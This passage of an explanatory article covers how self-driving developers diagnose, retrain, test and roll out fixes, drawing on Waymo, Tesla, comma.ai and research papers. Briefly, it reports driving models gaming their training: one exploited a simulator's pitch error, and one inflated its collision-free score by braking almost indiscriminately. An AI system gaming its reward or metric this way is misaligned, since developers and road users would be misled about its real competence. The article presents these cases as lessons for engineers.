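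Public accounts of the recall don't identify which part of the software Waymo changed. According to The Straits Times, the company described the purpose only as strengthening how its cars handle "intersections with manual traffic control". AutoSpies reports that Waymo sent out updates from mid-September.

The first cars therefore received a correction about four months after the crash, and the last received it after 26 weeks, on 6 November. The school bus hotfix reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. The 26 weeks would fit retraining or a new component, but Waymo may instead have written a simple rule and held it for a regular release. Some of the delay may not have been due to engineering, since AutoSpies reports that Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should respond to officers directing traffic.

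## Retraining: adding the failure to the data of the next model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that together determine its output. Engineers can't pick out the few that make a car miss a chain across a driveway. To correct a network, they change its training data or objective and retrain it, which adjusts the weights.

Retraining is a repeating process. Engineers describe the failure, find recordings of similar scenes, label them, set some aside as a test and add the rest to the training data. They train the network, compare it with the old one and release it if it is better. They start again when the cars run into new failures. Tesla calls its version of this process a data engine, and Waymo calls its own a data flywheel.

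Engineers can train the network from scratch on the enlarged data or continue training from the existing weights. Continuing usually takes much less computation. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), uses the term "post-training" for a later stage that continues from existing weights and is meant to produce good driving in closed loop rather than a close match with recordings.

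### How widely to describe a failure

If a car hits a parked fire engine, engineers could collect more scenes with parked fire engines, or scenes with any emergency or service vehicle standing in traffic. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, argue for the wider set. They cite a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023, after which they found no reports of similar crashes. In 2025, the same driving system failed at a parked school bus, in a potentially fatal crash. They conclude that the developer had fixed the problem only for fire engines. The evidence for this is weak, because a lack of reported crashes doesn't show that the developer fixed anything.

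Their mathematical argument is stronger. Suppose there are M different failure scenarios, one of them turns up at random in each round of the loop, and engineers succeed in fixing it with probability p. The expected number of rounds until they have fixed them all is:

**rounds = (M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)**

The sum grows because the last scenarios take the longest to appear. With 1,000 scenarios and a 50% chance of success, engineers need nearly 15,000 rounds on average, including 2,000 for the last scenario alone.

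Suppose they sort the scenarios into 100 groups of ten and try to fix a whole group each round. The same formula applies, with 100 in place of 1,000. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeds, they finish in about 5,200 rounds. Fixing scenarios in groups isn't always faster, though. With groups of two and the same 10% success rate, they would need about 34,000 rounds.

The calculation assumes that a new fix never undoes an old one, and that engineers know which scenes present the same problem to the network. A person can see that a fire engine and a school bus present the same problem, but a network trained on fire engines may have learned to respond to their red paint, which would not help it with a school bus.

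### Finding similar scenes

Engineers search their existing recordings and set triggers to collect new ones. Suppose the failure involves a mattress on a freeway, and a car comes across one every 500,000 miles. The example fleet from earlier, which drives 100,000 miles a day, would need 250 days to record 50 mattresses.

A developer that can record data from customers' cars can collect examples much faster. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said in June 2026 that the company supplied its driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, according to the transcript in CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). If each vehicle drove 20 miles a day, together they would pass about 52 mattresses a day. The cars can record these scenes even when a human is driving, as long as a trigger flags the mattress as worth recording.

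#### Tesla's loop in 2021

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described an early version of the loop at a computer vision conference in June 2021. Tesla was removing radar from its cars and needed a network that could estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from camera images alone.

Engineers trained a first version of the network and installed it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it made predictions but didn't control the car. They compared its predictions with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour. A disagreement suggested that at least one of them was wrong, so the clip was worth saving.

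Tesla used 221 hand-written triggers to choose video clips for training, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*. Some detected technical inconsistencies, such as different detections of an object from two cameras. Others detected situations engineers expected to be difficult, including tunnel entrances and cars with things on the roof. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported that the triggers took four months to develop.

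The team corrected the errors it found, added similar examples, retrained the network and sent it back to the cars to run in shadow mode. It did this seven times. The final dataset had a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of video, with six billion labelled objects.

Shadow mode suits perception better than planning. If the shadow network estimates that a car is 40 metres away and the radar measures 60, engineers can find out which is right. But if the network would have braked and the driver didn't, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after braking.

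#### What has changed since

An audience member asked Karpathy whether Tesla could automate the triggers. He doubted it, because a person has to realise that driving out of a tunnel is difficult before anyone can write a trigger for it.

Tesla has since automated part of the search. In October 2025, Elluswamy listed three methods: explicit triggers, small neural networks that detect particular scenarios, and a constant comparison of the model's predictions with what then happened (CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025)). The comparison can pick up a pedestrian who unexpectedly steps into the road, even if nobody specified that situation beforehand. A person still has to decide which scenarios the small networks should detect.

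Waymo's automated evaluator, the Critic, can flag bad driving even when nothing surprising happened. Developers need this kind of check when nobody is behind the wheel, because they have no driver's reaction to compare with the software's.

### Labelling the clips and holding some back

For a perception network, the label describes what is in the scene. Software can do much of the labelling because it can use the whole clip. An object 150 metres ahead may be a vague pale shape, but five seconds later the car passes it and it is clearly a mattress. The software can then apply that label to the earlier frames. Tesla did this with networks too slow to run in a car, checked their output against radar and had people clean up the results. Waymo also uses automatic labelling.

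To retrain a driving model on a failure, engineers need to label it with the path the car should have taken, but the recording contains only the wrong path. If a human took over, engineers can use the human's path from that moment, although the takeover may have come too late to show how the car could have avoided the problem. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event and trains on that.

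Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. The driverless miles provide examples of situations its own cars get into, but a model that copies the fleet's driving will also copy any bad habit that the Critic fails to detect.

Engineers must also keep some examples out of training to test whether the network has only memorized the others. According to NVIDIA, Tesla ran its 2021 network through the collected scenes until it stopped making mistakes on them, but the network could have memorized those scenes.

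In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach existing driving models to handle a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Of 140 recorded street scenes, they used 100 for training, 20 to choose between versions of a model, and 20 for a test that played no part in any decision. They split the scenes by recording, so no drive supplied both training and test material.

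The sealed set is necessary because a test also stops being a fair measure once engineers use it to choose a version. Suppose they have 20 equally good versions that each handle 70% of such scenes, and they test them all on 200 scenes. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 76% on average by luck alone. Engineers would need to test it on fresh scenes to see that it is no better than the others.

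### Fifty clips in a million

Fifty new clips make up only 0.005% of a training set of a million, so they have little effect on the network. Engineers can correct for this by sampling the new clips more often. If they sample each one 200 times as often as an ordinary clip, the 50 clips count as 10,000 and make up about 1% of the training examples.

The network then learns that mattresses are common. In the original data, the odds that a clip contained one were about 1 to 20,000. In the reweighted data they are about 1 to 100, or 200 times as high. These are prior odds, meaning the odds before the network has processed the details of the scene. They have a large effect on the network's output when the image is unclear, but little when the mattress is in plain view.

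Suppose the million clips also include 1,000 with a pale patch of repaired concrete that looks like a mattress from far away. The table gives the probability a well-trained network would assign to "mattress" for such a shape.

| Training data | Mattress clips count as | Concrete clips count as | Probability of a mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Mattress clips drawn 200 times as often | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
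| Both drawn 200 times as often | 10,000 | 200,000 | 5% |

In the second row, the car brakes hard for concrete. In the third, the probability is correct again, and the network has trained on many more examples of both kinds of scene. It is therefore more likely to learn the details that distinguish them, such as the shadow along the edge of a mattress.

The developer may want some extra caution. Drawing a clip 200 times as often has roughly the same effect as giving a mistake on it 200 times the weight, and hitting a mattress at 65 mph is worse than slowing down for concrete. But braking hard on a freeway can also cause a crash, so the developer should consider both risks when choosing the weight. If the network outputs a probability, engineers can also correct for the extra draws after training by dividing its odds by 200, but an end-to-end model that outputs a path has no probability to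 correct.

Repetition may also lead the network to learn the particular stretches of freeway in the mattress clips instead of what a mattress looks like. If training draws a million clips in total, each mattress clip comes up about 200 times.

#### Needless braking, measured

For every scene with a hidden pedestrian, Luo and colleagues made a control scene with the same parked vehicle and nobody behind it. When they left the control scenes out of training, the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, rose from 75% to 94%.

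The model achieved this large apparent improvement by learning to brake almost regardless of what was there. In the control scenes, its score for forward progress fell from 0.67 to 0.22, and its score for braking harder once a pedestrian came into view fell from 0.17 to 0.04.

Another of their models, LAW, behaved this way before any retraining. Its collision-free rate was 97% because it hardly moved, and it braked needlessly in every control scene. After five rounds of retraining, it braked needlessly in less than 1% of control scenes. Its collision-free rate fell to 79%, so the retrained model would look worse if judged by collisions alone.

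### Examples that no car recorded

If a developer has too few recordings, it can make more. Luo and colleagues turned recordings of streets into three-dimensional models, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They varied the timing so that the pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before the car would reach them. A simple rule-based driving program, given the events in advance, supplied the correct path.

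After each round of training, the researchers made more scenes of the kinds the model still failed, in proportion to how often it failed them. For example, if it failed 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of scenes in four ranges of timing, from the tightest to the easiest, those ranges would get about 185, 123, 62 and 31 of the next 400 scenes. With the same amount of training, this method brought ReCogDrive to a collision-free rate of 75%, compared with about 69% when the researchers spread the new scenes evenly or at random.

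Over five rounds and 2,100 scenes with pedestrians, ReCogDrive improved from 39% to 77%, and a second model, AutoVLA, improved from 26% to 58%. AutoVLA gained almost nothing in the last round. Both models had mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, as the rule-based driver did, but they still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. So even many examples aimed at one failure left much of it uncorrected, at least in these small research models and very tight scenes.

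#### Generated video

Developers can also generate training scenes with a world model, the kind of generative network that Waymo uses for closed-loop simulation. Tesla's world model produces video for all eight cameras. Elluswamy pointed out that Tesla can train it on any driving, good or bad, because it only has to learn what happens after an action. Engineers can use it to alter a recording of an uneventful highway drive so that a neighbouring car cuts in.

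Waymo builds its world model on Genie 3, a Google model trained on a huge variety of videos. The world model can therefore generate situations that no Waymo vehicle has recorded, which could help with hazards that are too rare to collect data on.

The developer has to trust that the generated world behaves like the real one. If generated floodwater looks shallower than real floodwater of the same depth, the car learns to misjudge the depth of real water. Companies mostly judge their simulators' realism themselves. Waabi claims a realism score of 99.7% by its own method, while Waymo cites internal benchmarks, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, wants developers to prove their simulators' realism before regulators rely on simulated tests. This requirement is reasonable, though it would benefit her company.

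#### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Nobody has to supply the correct path, which helps in situations that human drivers also handle badly. Waymo trains its driving model this way, and the Critic evaluates the results.

In *Towards the Era of Post-Training for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to scenes where a model performed badly. They rebuilt the scenes in a simulator, generated harder variations and trained the model on them. For a model first trained on 50,000 scenes, this improved performance in rare, dangerous situations as much as about 14 times more ordinary training data would have.

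They also tried it on a production system from Huawei, where some of them work. The system had been trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In a simulator with over 10,000 scenarios, the extra training cut collisions by up to 45.5%. The retrained system then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a driver having to take over. The road test is weak evidence, because a system that needed a takeover every 67 kilometres on average would still have a 5% chance of driving 200 without one. The simulator result is more informative, though it comes from the developers' own platform.

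#### Doing well on recordings, badly on the road

Retraining can improve a model's plans on recorded scenes but make its driving worse. After five rounds of training on fixed examples, AutoVLA planned fewer collisions. But when Luo and colleagues let it steer in a simulator, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of attempts, compared with 36% for the original model. Two more rounds, this time in closed loop, reduced the rate to 12%.

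Even the simulator's ranking of the software versions may not hold on a real road. In simulation, ReCogDrive passed the pedestrian safely in 15% of attempts before retraining, 43% after training on fixed examples and 86% after the additional closed-loop training. The researchers then tested all three versions in a real car on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original passed safely in one of five attempts, the second version in four and the third in two.

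Five attempts are too few to show whether the second version is better than the original. If the two were equally good, luck would still produce a gap at least that large in the second version's favour about one time in ten. But the version that did best in simulation clearly didn't stand out on the track. Luo and colleagues suspect that their closed-loop training made the model concentrate on the first point of its planned path at the expense of the rest.

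### When more data does not help: comma.ai's bugs

The retraining described above assumes that the network failed because it was trained on too few examples. A network can also fail because its training examples are wrong, or because its input in the car differs from its input in training. Comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver assistance software openpilot, has published an unusually frank history of such mistakes.

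In 2017, openpilot tended to drive slightly to the right. Its developers noticed this but couldn't explain it for months. They trained the network on paths calculated partly from the readings of gyroscopes, which measure rotation. These readings drift as a gyroscope warms up, and the software corrected for the drift only when the car was standing still. Once the car set off, the device got warmer and the correction became wrong. This happened similarly on every device, so the training paths all leaned in the same direction.

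The developers had to correct the method that calculated the paths and then retrain, because more recordings would not have fixed the problem. If each path has a random error of 40 centimetres and a shared error of 5 centimetres, averaging over 10,000 clips reduces the random error to 0.4 centimetres but leaves the shared error at 5.

In 2019, some cars left clearly marked lanes in bright daylight because the driving network detected a lane line in the middle of the lane. The labelling software had made the same mistake in the network's training data, marking sunlight reflected off the car's bonnet as a painted line. The developers first retrained the labelling software on correctly labelled examples of reflections, then used it to relabel the data and retrained the driving network. Adding more sunny drives without fixing the labelling software would have reinforced the mistake.

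A year later, drivers complained that openpilot cut corners on long bends at night. The software that reconstructed the car's motion was tracking the edge of the headlight beam on the lane markings. Because that edge moves with the car, the training paths were too close to the inside of the bend.

#### A simulator the model could exploit

Another bug came from comma.ai's simulator. A real car's nose dips when it brakes and rises when it accelerates, but in the simulator, acceleration didn't produce the right change in pitch, and the network could exploit this error during training. With the resulting model, openpilot kept whatever speed it started with instead of settling on a sensible highway speed, so it might drive at 55 mph indefinitely on an empty road.

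The developers then made the simulated car pitch realistically. Before the change, none of nine test runs reached the right speed, and afterwards two of six did. They considered this much better, but four runs still failed and the improvement could easily be luck. If the change had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in seven.

#### A different picture in the car

The developers made the same mistake four times, processing camera images differently in the car than in training. Some of their cameras produced smaller images than the network expected, so the software had to fill in the border. In one case, the training software repeated the pixels at the edge, while the software in the car used zeros, which appeared as a green band. The training images had no such band, and the network drove worse.

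Engineers can find a mismatch like this by running the same recording through both sets of software and comparing the images that reach the network. They can find labelling errors by checking the labels in scenes similar to the failure. Both checks take much less time than collecting more data and retraining, so it makes sense to do them first.

### Why retraining can break what worked

Even if the labels are right and the network learns to recognise mattresses, it may get worse at other tasks, because it uses many of the same weights for different tasks. A weight that helps it detect a mattress may also help it detect a pale van. Training changes the weight if that reduces the average error on the training data, which may make the network slightly worse at detecting pale vans. Researchers call it forgetting when a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

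In Tesla's 2021 network, separate branches for different tasks shared a base that processed the images. An engineer could retrain one branch without affecting the others, but retraining the base changed the input to every branch, so any branch's output could change.

In June 2026, Elluswamy described the resulting problem as "whack-a-mole", where fixing one thing breaks another. He argued that a single large model reduces this problem because engineers can train it on all the data at once and give it enough capacity to learn everything. This would plausibly reduce forgetting, since the old examples remain in the training data. But the model could still get worse at scenes missing from the data, and Elluswamy added that developers still need good tests to catch this.

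#### Better on average, worse in places

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied these losses in image classifiers. It uses "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls the opposite a "positive flip".

A better average can hide many negative flips. In this invented example, engineers test two versions of a driving model on 10,000 scenes.

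| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 9,380 | 120 | 9,500 |
| Old version failed | 220 | 280 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The success rate rises from 95% to 96%, but the new version fails in 120 scenes that the old one handled. These make up 30% of its failures. The new version is probably worth having if those scenes are scattered among harmless situations, but not if 40 of them involve school buses. The success rate is 96% in both cases, so engineers have to look at the new failures one by one or at least sort them by type.

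Negative flips can occur even if engineers don't change the data. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes.

#### Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest precaution, called replay, is to keep training on old examples alongside the new ones. Luo and colleagues mixed ordinary driving data and some scenes from earlier rounds into the training data for each new round. They also rejected any version whose error on ordinary driving was more than 10% above the original model's. After five rounds, ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving was 3% higher than at the start, and AutoVLA's was 13% lower.

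Another precaution is to retrain only part of the network. ReCogDrive retrained the part that plans the path and froze the part that interprets the images. This preserves the frozen part's abilities, but it can't correct a failure of perception.

Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation. Engineers train the new model to reproduce the old model's output as well as to give the right answer, and they count the first goal more heavily on examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, training minimises:

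**error on the task + w × difference from the old model**

The weight w is large where the old model was right and small where it was wrong, so the new model can avoid repeating the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues also found that using several networks together as the old model reduced negative flips further without losing accuracy. They worked with single images, though. A driving model chooses a new action several times a second, and one different choice can lead it into a scene that the old model would never have reached.

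#### Teaching a second skill

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model could keep one new skill while learning another. They took the models that had learned about hidden pedestrians and gave them four rounds of training on stop signs. AutoVLA's collision-free rate with pedestrians hardly changed, from 57.9% to 56.9%. ReCogDrive's dropped from 76.5% to 66.9% after the second round, a loss of a quarter of what it had gained on pedestrians, then recovered to 73.3%.

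Both models learned to handle stop signs less well as a second skill than as a first. AutoVLA stopped properly before the line in 60% of cases, compared with 90% when the original model learned the skill. For ReCogDrive, the figures were 36% and 67%. The experiment doesn't show why, but it suggests that the order in which a developer adds fixes can matter.

A hand-written rule to stop applies every time the car detects a stop sign, but a retrained network can still miss stops. Before retraining, ReCogDrive never stopped properly at the signs and AutoVLA did so in 10% of cases. Even the best retrained version missed one stop in ten.

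Chang and colleagues note that each round of retraining can introduce regressions and requires more testing. A developer can limit both by collecting many failures and correcting them in one round. However, this delays the correction of the earliest failures, and the developer may need to keep a restriction or patch in place in the meantime.

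## How a fix is tested, released and shown to work

After engineers patch a rule or retrain a network, the developer must decide whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one. Engineers need more than one test to find out whether it handles the failure they recorded, whether it handles other situations of the same kind, and whether it has become worse at anything else.

| Test | What engineers learn from it | What they can miss |
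|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Whether the new version decides differently in the recorded failure | What happens after that decision |
| Varied simulation | Whether the fix works at other speeds, distances and timings | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Held-out scenes | Whether the fix works in recordings that engineers did not use to develop it | Forms of the hazard that no car has recorded |
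| Regression suite | Whether the car has lost abilities | Abilities that nobody wrote a test for |
| Supervised road driving | Whether software, sensors and brakes work together on real roads | Rare hazards |

### From the recorded failure to the road

Log replay is reliable only while the new version drives much as the old one did. Suppose the old version drove past a stopped school bus at 10 metres per second, and the new version brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The simulated car is 1.5 metres behind the recorded car after one second and 13.5 metres behind after three, so the camera images show the street from the wrong place. The recorded traffic doesn't react to the braking either, so a following car may run into the simulated one. The replay is therefore good evidence that the new version brakes for the bus, but it doesn't reliably show what happens afterwards.

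Engineers need closed-loop simulation for that. It also lets them vary details of the scene, such as the car's speed, its distance from the bus, when the stop arm comes out and where the children are. Ten values for each of six such details make a million combinations, so engineers usually test a sample.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a way to judge the results from such a sample. Testers first apply fixed rules, and a version that breaks any of them fails regardless of its other results. If it breaks none, they estimate how likely and how severe its remaining failures are, and compare the result with a tolerable level of risk. A fixed rule suits the school bus case because a car should never pass a bus that is loading children. A risk estimate is better for braking at a possible puddle, because needless braking can also be dangerous.

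The share of simulated scenes that a version fails can be higher than its failure rate on the road, because engineers deliberately simulate many hard scenes. For example, if a hard kind of scene makes up half of the simulated runs but 1% of real encounters, a version that fails 4% of those scenes and no others fails 2% of the simulated runs but only 0.04% of real encounters.

Held-out scenes matter for testing hand-written patches as well as networks. A programmer who adjusts a threshold until the software handles ten recorded failures correctly has fitted the threshold to those ten recordings, and it may be wrong for other scenes.

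A regression suite will usually show some new failures even if the fix did no harm. If each version passes each of 1,000 scenes 95% of the time, and engineers run every scene once with each version, about 50 scenes will go from a pass to a failure by chance. Engineers therefore have to rerun the scenes whose results changed. They also have to review each scene where the new version really does worse, because a better average can hide new failures in dangerous scenes.

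Supervised driving on public roads can reveal faults that simulation leaves out, such as the differences comma.ai found between how its training software and its cars processed images. But it is a slow way to test rare hazards. Twenty test cars that each drive 150 miles a day will encounter a hazard that occurs once per 20,000 miles about once a week. Developers can stage encounters instead, as Waymo did with seven school buses in an Austin parking lot, though only after the hotfix had reached every car.

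### How many clean encounters it takes

Suppose the software fails in a share p of its encounters with some hazard. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is:

**(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)**

This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, since e^-3 is 0.0498. After n clean encounters, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a version with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

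In an invented example, a fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day, and its old software failed at one in 2,000. The table shows how many encounters without a failure the developer needs before it can make various claims about the new version.

| Claim | Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is better | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 12 |
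| It is at least five times better | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| It is at least ten times better | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 120 |

A developer can ship a hotfix much faster than it can prove a large improvement. Waymo had the school bus hotfix on every car within 18 days of deciding to ship it. A fleet like the one in the invented example would need four months to show a tenfold improvement. By then the developer would probably have released another version, which might behave differently.

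Even a new version that is ten times better has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 6,000 encounters. After one failure, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 9,500 encounters to show any improvement. A version that is exactly ten times better has only a 5% chance of getting through 60,000 encounters without a failure, so it must be much more than ten times better for the developer to have a good chance of showing a tenfold improvement.

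The old failure rate is an estimate too. If the developer estimated one in 2,000 from five failures in 10,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 860 and one in 6,200. If it was one in 6,200, the developer would need about 18,600 clean encounters to show any improvement, about three times as many as in the table.

The rule of three also assumes that encounters are independent. If the 500 daily encounters happen at the same 100 bus stops, 12 days of driving is closer to many repeats of 100 scenes than to 6,000 different ones. A fault that appears only at an unusual stop could go undetected.

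Monitoring also has to catch every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and the developer needs 12,000 encounters without a detected failure to show any improvement. Austin's school district kept finding violations after Waymo's hotfix because its buses carry their own cameras, but few other hazards are recorded independently.

A simulator can run 60,000 encounters overnight, and the developer can apply the rule to them. But the resulting limit holds on the road only if the simulated buses, drivers and children behave like real ones. Engineers can partly check this by simulating encounters the fleet has already had and comparing the simulated outcomes with what actually happened.

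### Starting with a few cars

The developer can't wait for road driving to prove that a fix works before releasing it, so it usually rolls the new version out in stages to limit the damage a bad one could do.

Suppose a mistake in the school bus patch makes the new version fail at one bus in 50. The developer installs it on 5% of the hypothetical fleet, and those cars meet 25 buses a day. Over four days, there is an 87% chance of at least one failure, and the expected number is two. If the developer had installed the version on the whole fleet at once, the expected number over the same four days would have been 40.

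But if the patch did nothing and the cars still fail at one bus in 2,000, the chance of at least one failure in those four days is only 5%. A small first stage protects against a serious new fault, but it can't confirm that the fix works.

The developer should decide before the rollout which results will stop it, because engineers who have spent weeks on a fix may be tempted to explain a failure away. For example, the developer could stop if cars with the new version fail at two buses in their first 1,000 encounters. This rule has a 9% chance of stopping the rollout if the new version is no better than the old one, and a 96% chance if it fails ten times as often. With a quarter of the fleet on the new version, 1,000 encounters take eight days.

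Developers also need rules for side effects, such as more frequent hard braking than in cars running the old version on the same streets. Each extra rule makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A sensible compromise is to stop the release at once for an injury but wait for a second bad result on most other measures.

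Stopping the rollout of a fix is more complicated than stopping the rollout of a new feature, because the previous version has the original fault. If the developer returns the cars to that version, it must keep or add a temporary safeguard.

A slow rollout has the same drawback. If the developer updates cars at a steady pace, on average half the fleet is still running the old version during the rollout. Waymo's 12-day rollout of the school bus hotfix therefore allowed about as much driving on the faulty software as leaving the whole fleet unpatched for six more days. If the rollout had taken seven weeks, as the release for gates and chains did, the equivalent delay would have been more than 24 days.

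### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company decides whether to release a software version. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that the paper gives more detail than any developer had published before. The company applies the same analysis to software updates that affect safety, to new areas and to new vehicles.

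Absence of unreasonable risk means the remaining risk is acceptably low, not zero. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 automated driving rules use the same idea and take human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

Six of Waymo's twelve criteria concern engineering and management: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements checks, bug handling, tracking of known risks, and monitoring after release. The other six concern how the car drives: how well it avoids collisions that others start, its predicted collision rate, how often it obstructs traffic, how well it obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how it handles situations that could cause serious injuries.

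Under the criteria, engineers have to investigate the root cause of each bug, assess the worst harm it could plausibly do, and resolve every bug within the scope of the release. For the traffic rules it considers most important, Waymo compares the car's success rate per encounter or its number of violations per mile with a target. The success rate per encounter would be a suitable measure for a school bus patch, since the number of violations also depends on how many buses the cars meet.

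To check whether a fix causes harm elsewhere, Waymo predicts how often the new version will collide per million miles and compares this with earlier releases and with human drivers. It counts real collisions and simulates how collisions and near misses from the road would have gone with different driving. Waymo also has a separate target for improper stops and stranded cars, which should catch fixes that make the car too cautious. For example, cars that stopped at every puddle would never drive into a flood, but they would probably miss this target.

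Waymo also simulates dangerous moves by other road users and compares the car's reaction with that of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It grades the scenes in groups, each with its own minimum score. A new version can get worse in one scene and still pass if its results in the rest of the group keep the score at or above the minimum.

Outsiders can't use the criteria to check a release because Waymo hasn't published the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a version that narrowly misses. But the final judgement is partly qualitative, and no criterion automatically takes priority over the others. Even so, a single event has been enough to block a release or restrict the service.

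The employee responsible for each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to release it. The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operating domain, slowing the rollout, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where it is less sure of the software.

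A mileage cap is useful when the failure rate is uncertain. If the board thinks a new version will have a serious failure once every 1 million to 5 million miles, capping the first stage at 500,000 miles limits the expected number of serious failures to at most 0.5, even at the higher rate.

### Recall 25E-034: gates and chains

The public record of Waymo's recall over gates and chains shows little of this process. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and asked Waymo ten days later about seven collisions with such barriers, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reported 16 collisions in total, none with injuries.

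In its recall report to NHTSA, the company wrote that the software it rolled out in November and December 2024 had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. It gave no failure rate for either the old or the new version.

The last collision on Waymo's list happened in the middle of the rollout, and the company did not disclose which software version the car was running. The collision was a failure of the fix only if the car had the new version. If it still had the old one, a faster rollout might have prevented the collision.

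A rough calculation supports Waymo's claim. Nine collisions between late February and mid-December 2024 is about one every 32 days. At that rate, there would have been about four more between the end of the rollout on 26 December and the recall decision of 1 May 2025, and the chance of none would be about 2%. Waymo listed none from that period in its report of 12 May. If there really were none, the release very probably helped, but it isn't possible to tell from this whether it made the collisions three times rarer or 30 times rarer.

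Waymo attributed the collisions to how the car detected the barrier or how it responded. To show that the fix covered both kinds of failure, engineers would have had to test the car on thin chains that are hard to detect and on barriers that it had detected but handled badly. They would also have had to count needless stops at open driveways to check that the fix had not caused more of them. Waymo did not report either kind of result.

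### Approval before an update

Waymo didn't need NHTSA's approval to install that software. Elsewhere, a developer may need an authority's approval before changing how a car drives.

#### UN Regulation 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers software updates for cars and most other road vehicles. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022, and to all new complete vehicles since July 2026, if the maker uses updates to change approved characteristics after registration.

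The regulation mostly concerns the manufacturer's process. An authority audits how the company prepares, checks and records its updates, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The company itself must assess whether each update changes anything an authority has approved, and whether the original test results still cover the car. It must also record each update's purpose, the systems the update may affect and whether the company sought approval, and confirm that the update passed its checks.

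An authority does not have to examine every patch. If a change affects the technical performance or the documents that the regulation covers, the manufacturer has to notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for new tests. For example, a correction to a display may go out quickly, while a change to how the car brakes for pedestrians may have to wait.

The regulation also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This doesn't help with an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly, as Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 did.

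#### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform after release.

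The rules come in two legal forms. Countries, including those where manufacturers certify their own cars, can write the Global Technical Regulation into national law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles, and those countries recognise each other's approvals, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

Regulation 185 will take longer to enter into force than the month or so that UN News expected. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The EU must then publish it in its Official Journal, which is the last step in making such a regulation part of EU law, according to the European Commission (2025).

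Countries are already preparing changes. On 18 November 2026, China joined a proposal to authorise amendments to both texts, according to Newly Possible's wiki *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. So it is too early to tell how much evidence an authority will want before letting a developer release an urgent fix. The duty to monitor cars after release should at least give authorities better data on whether earlier fixes worked.

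#### China

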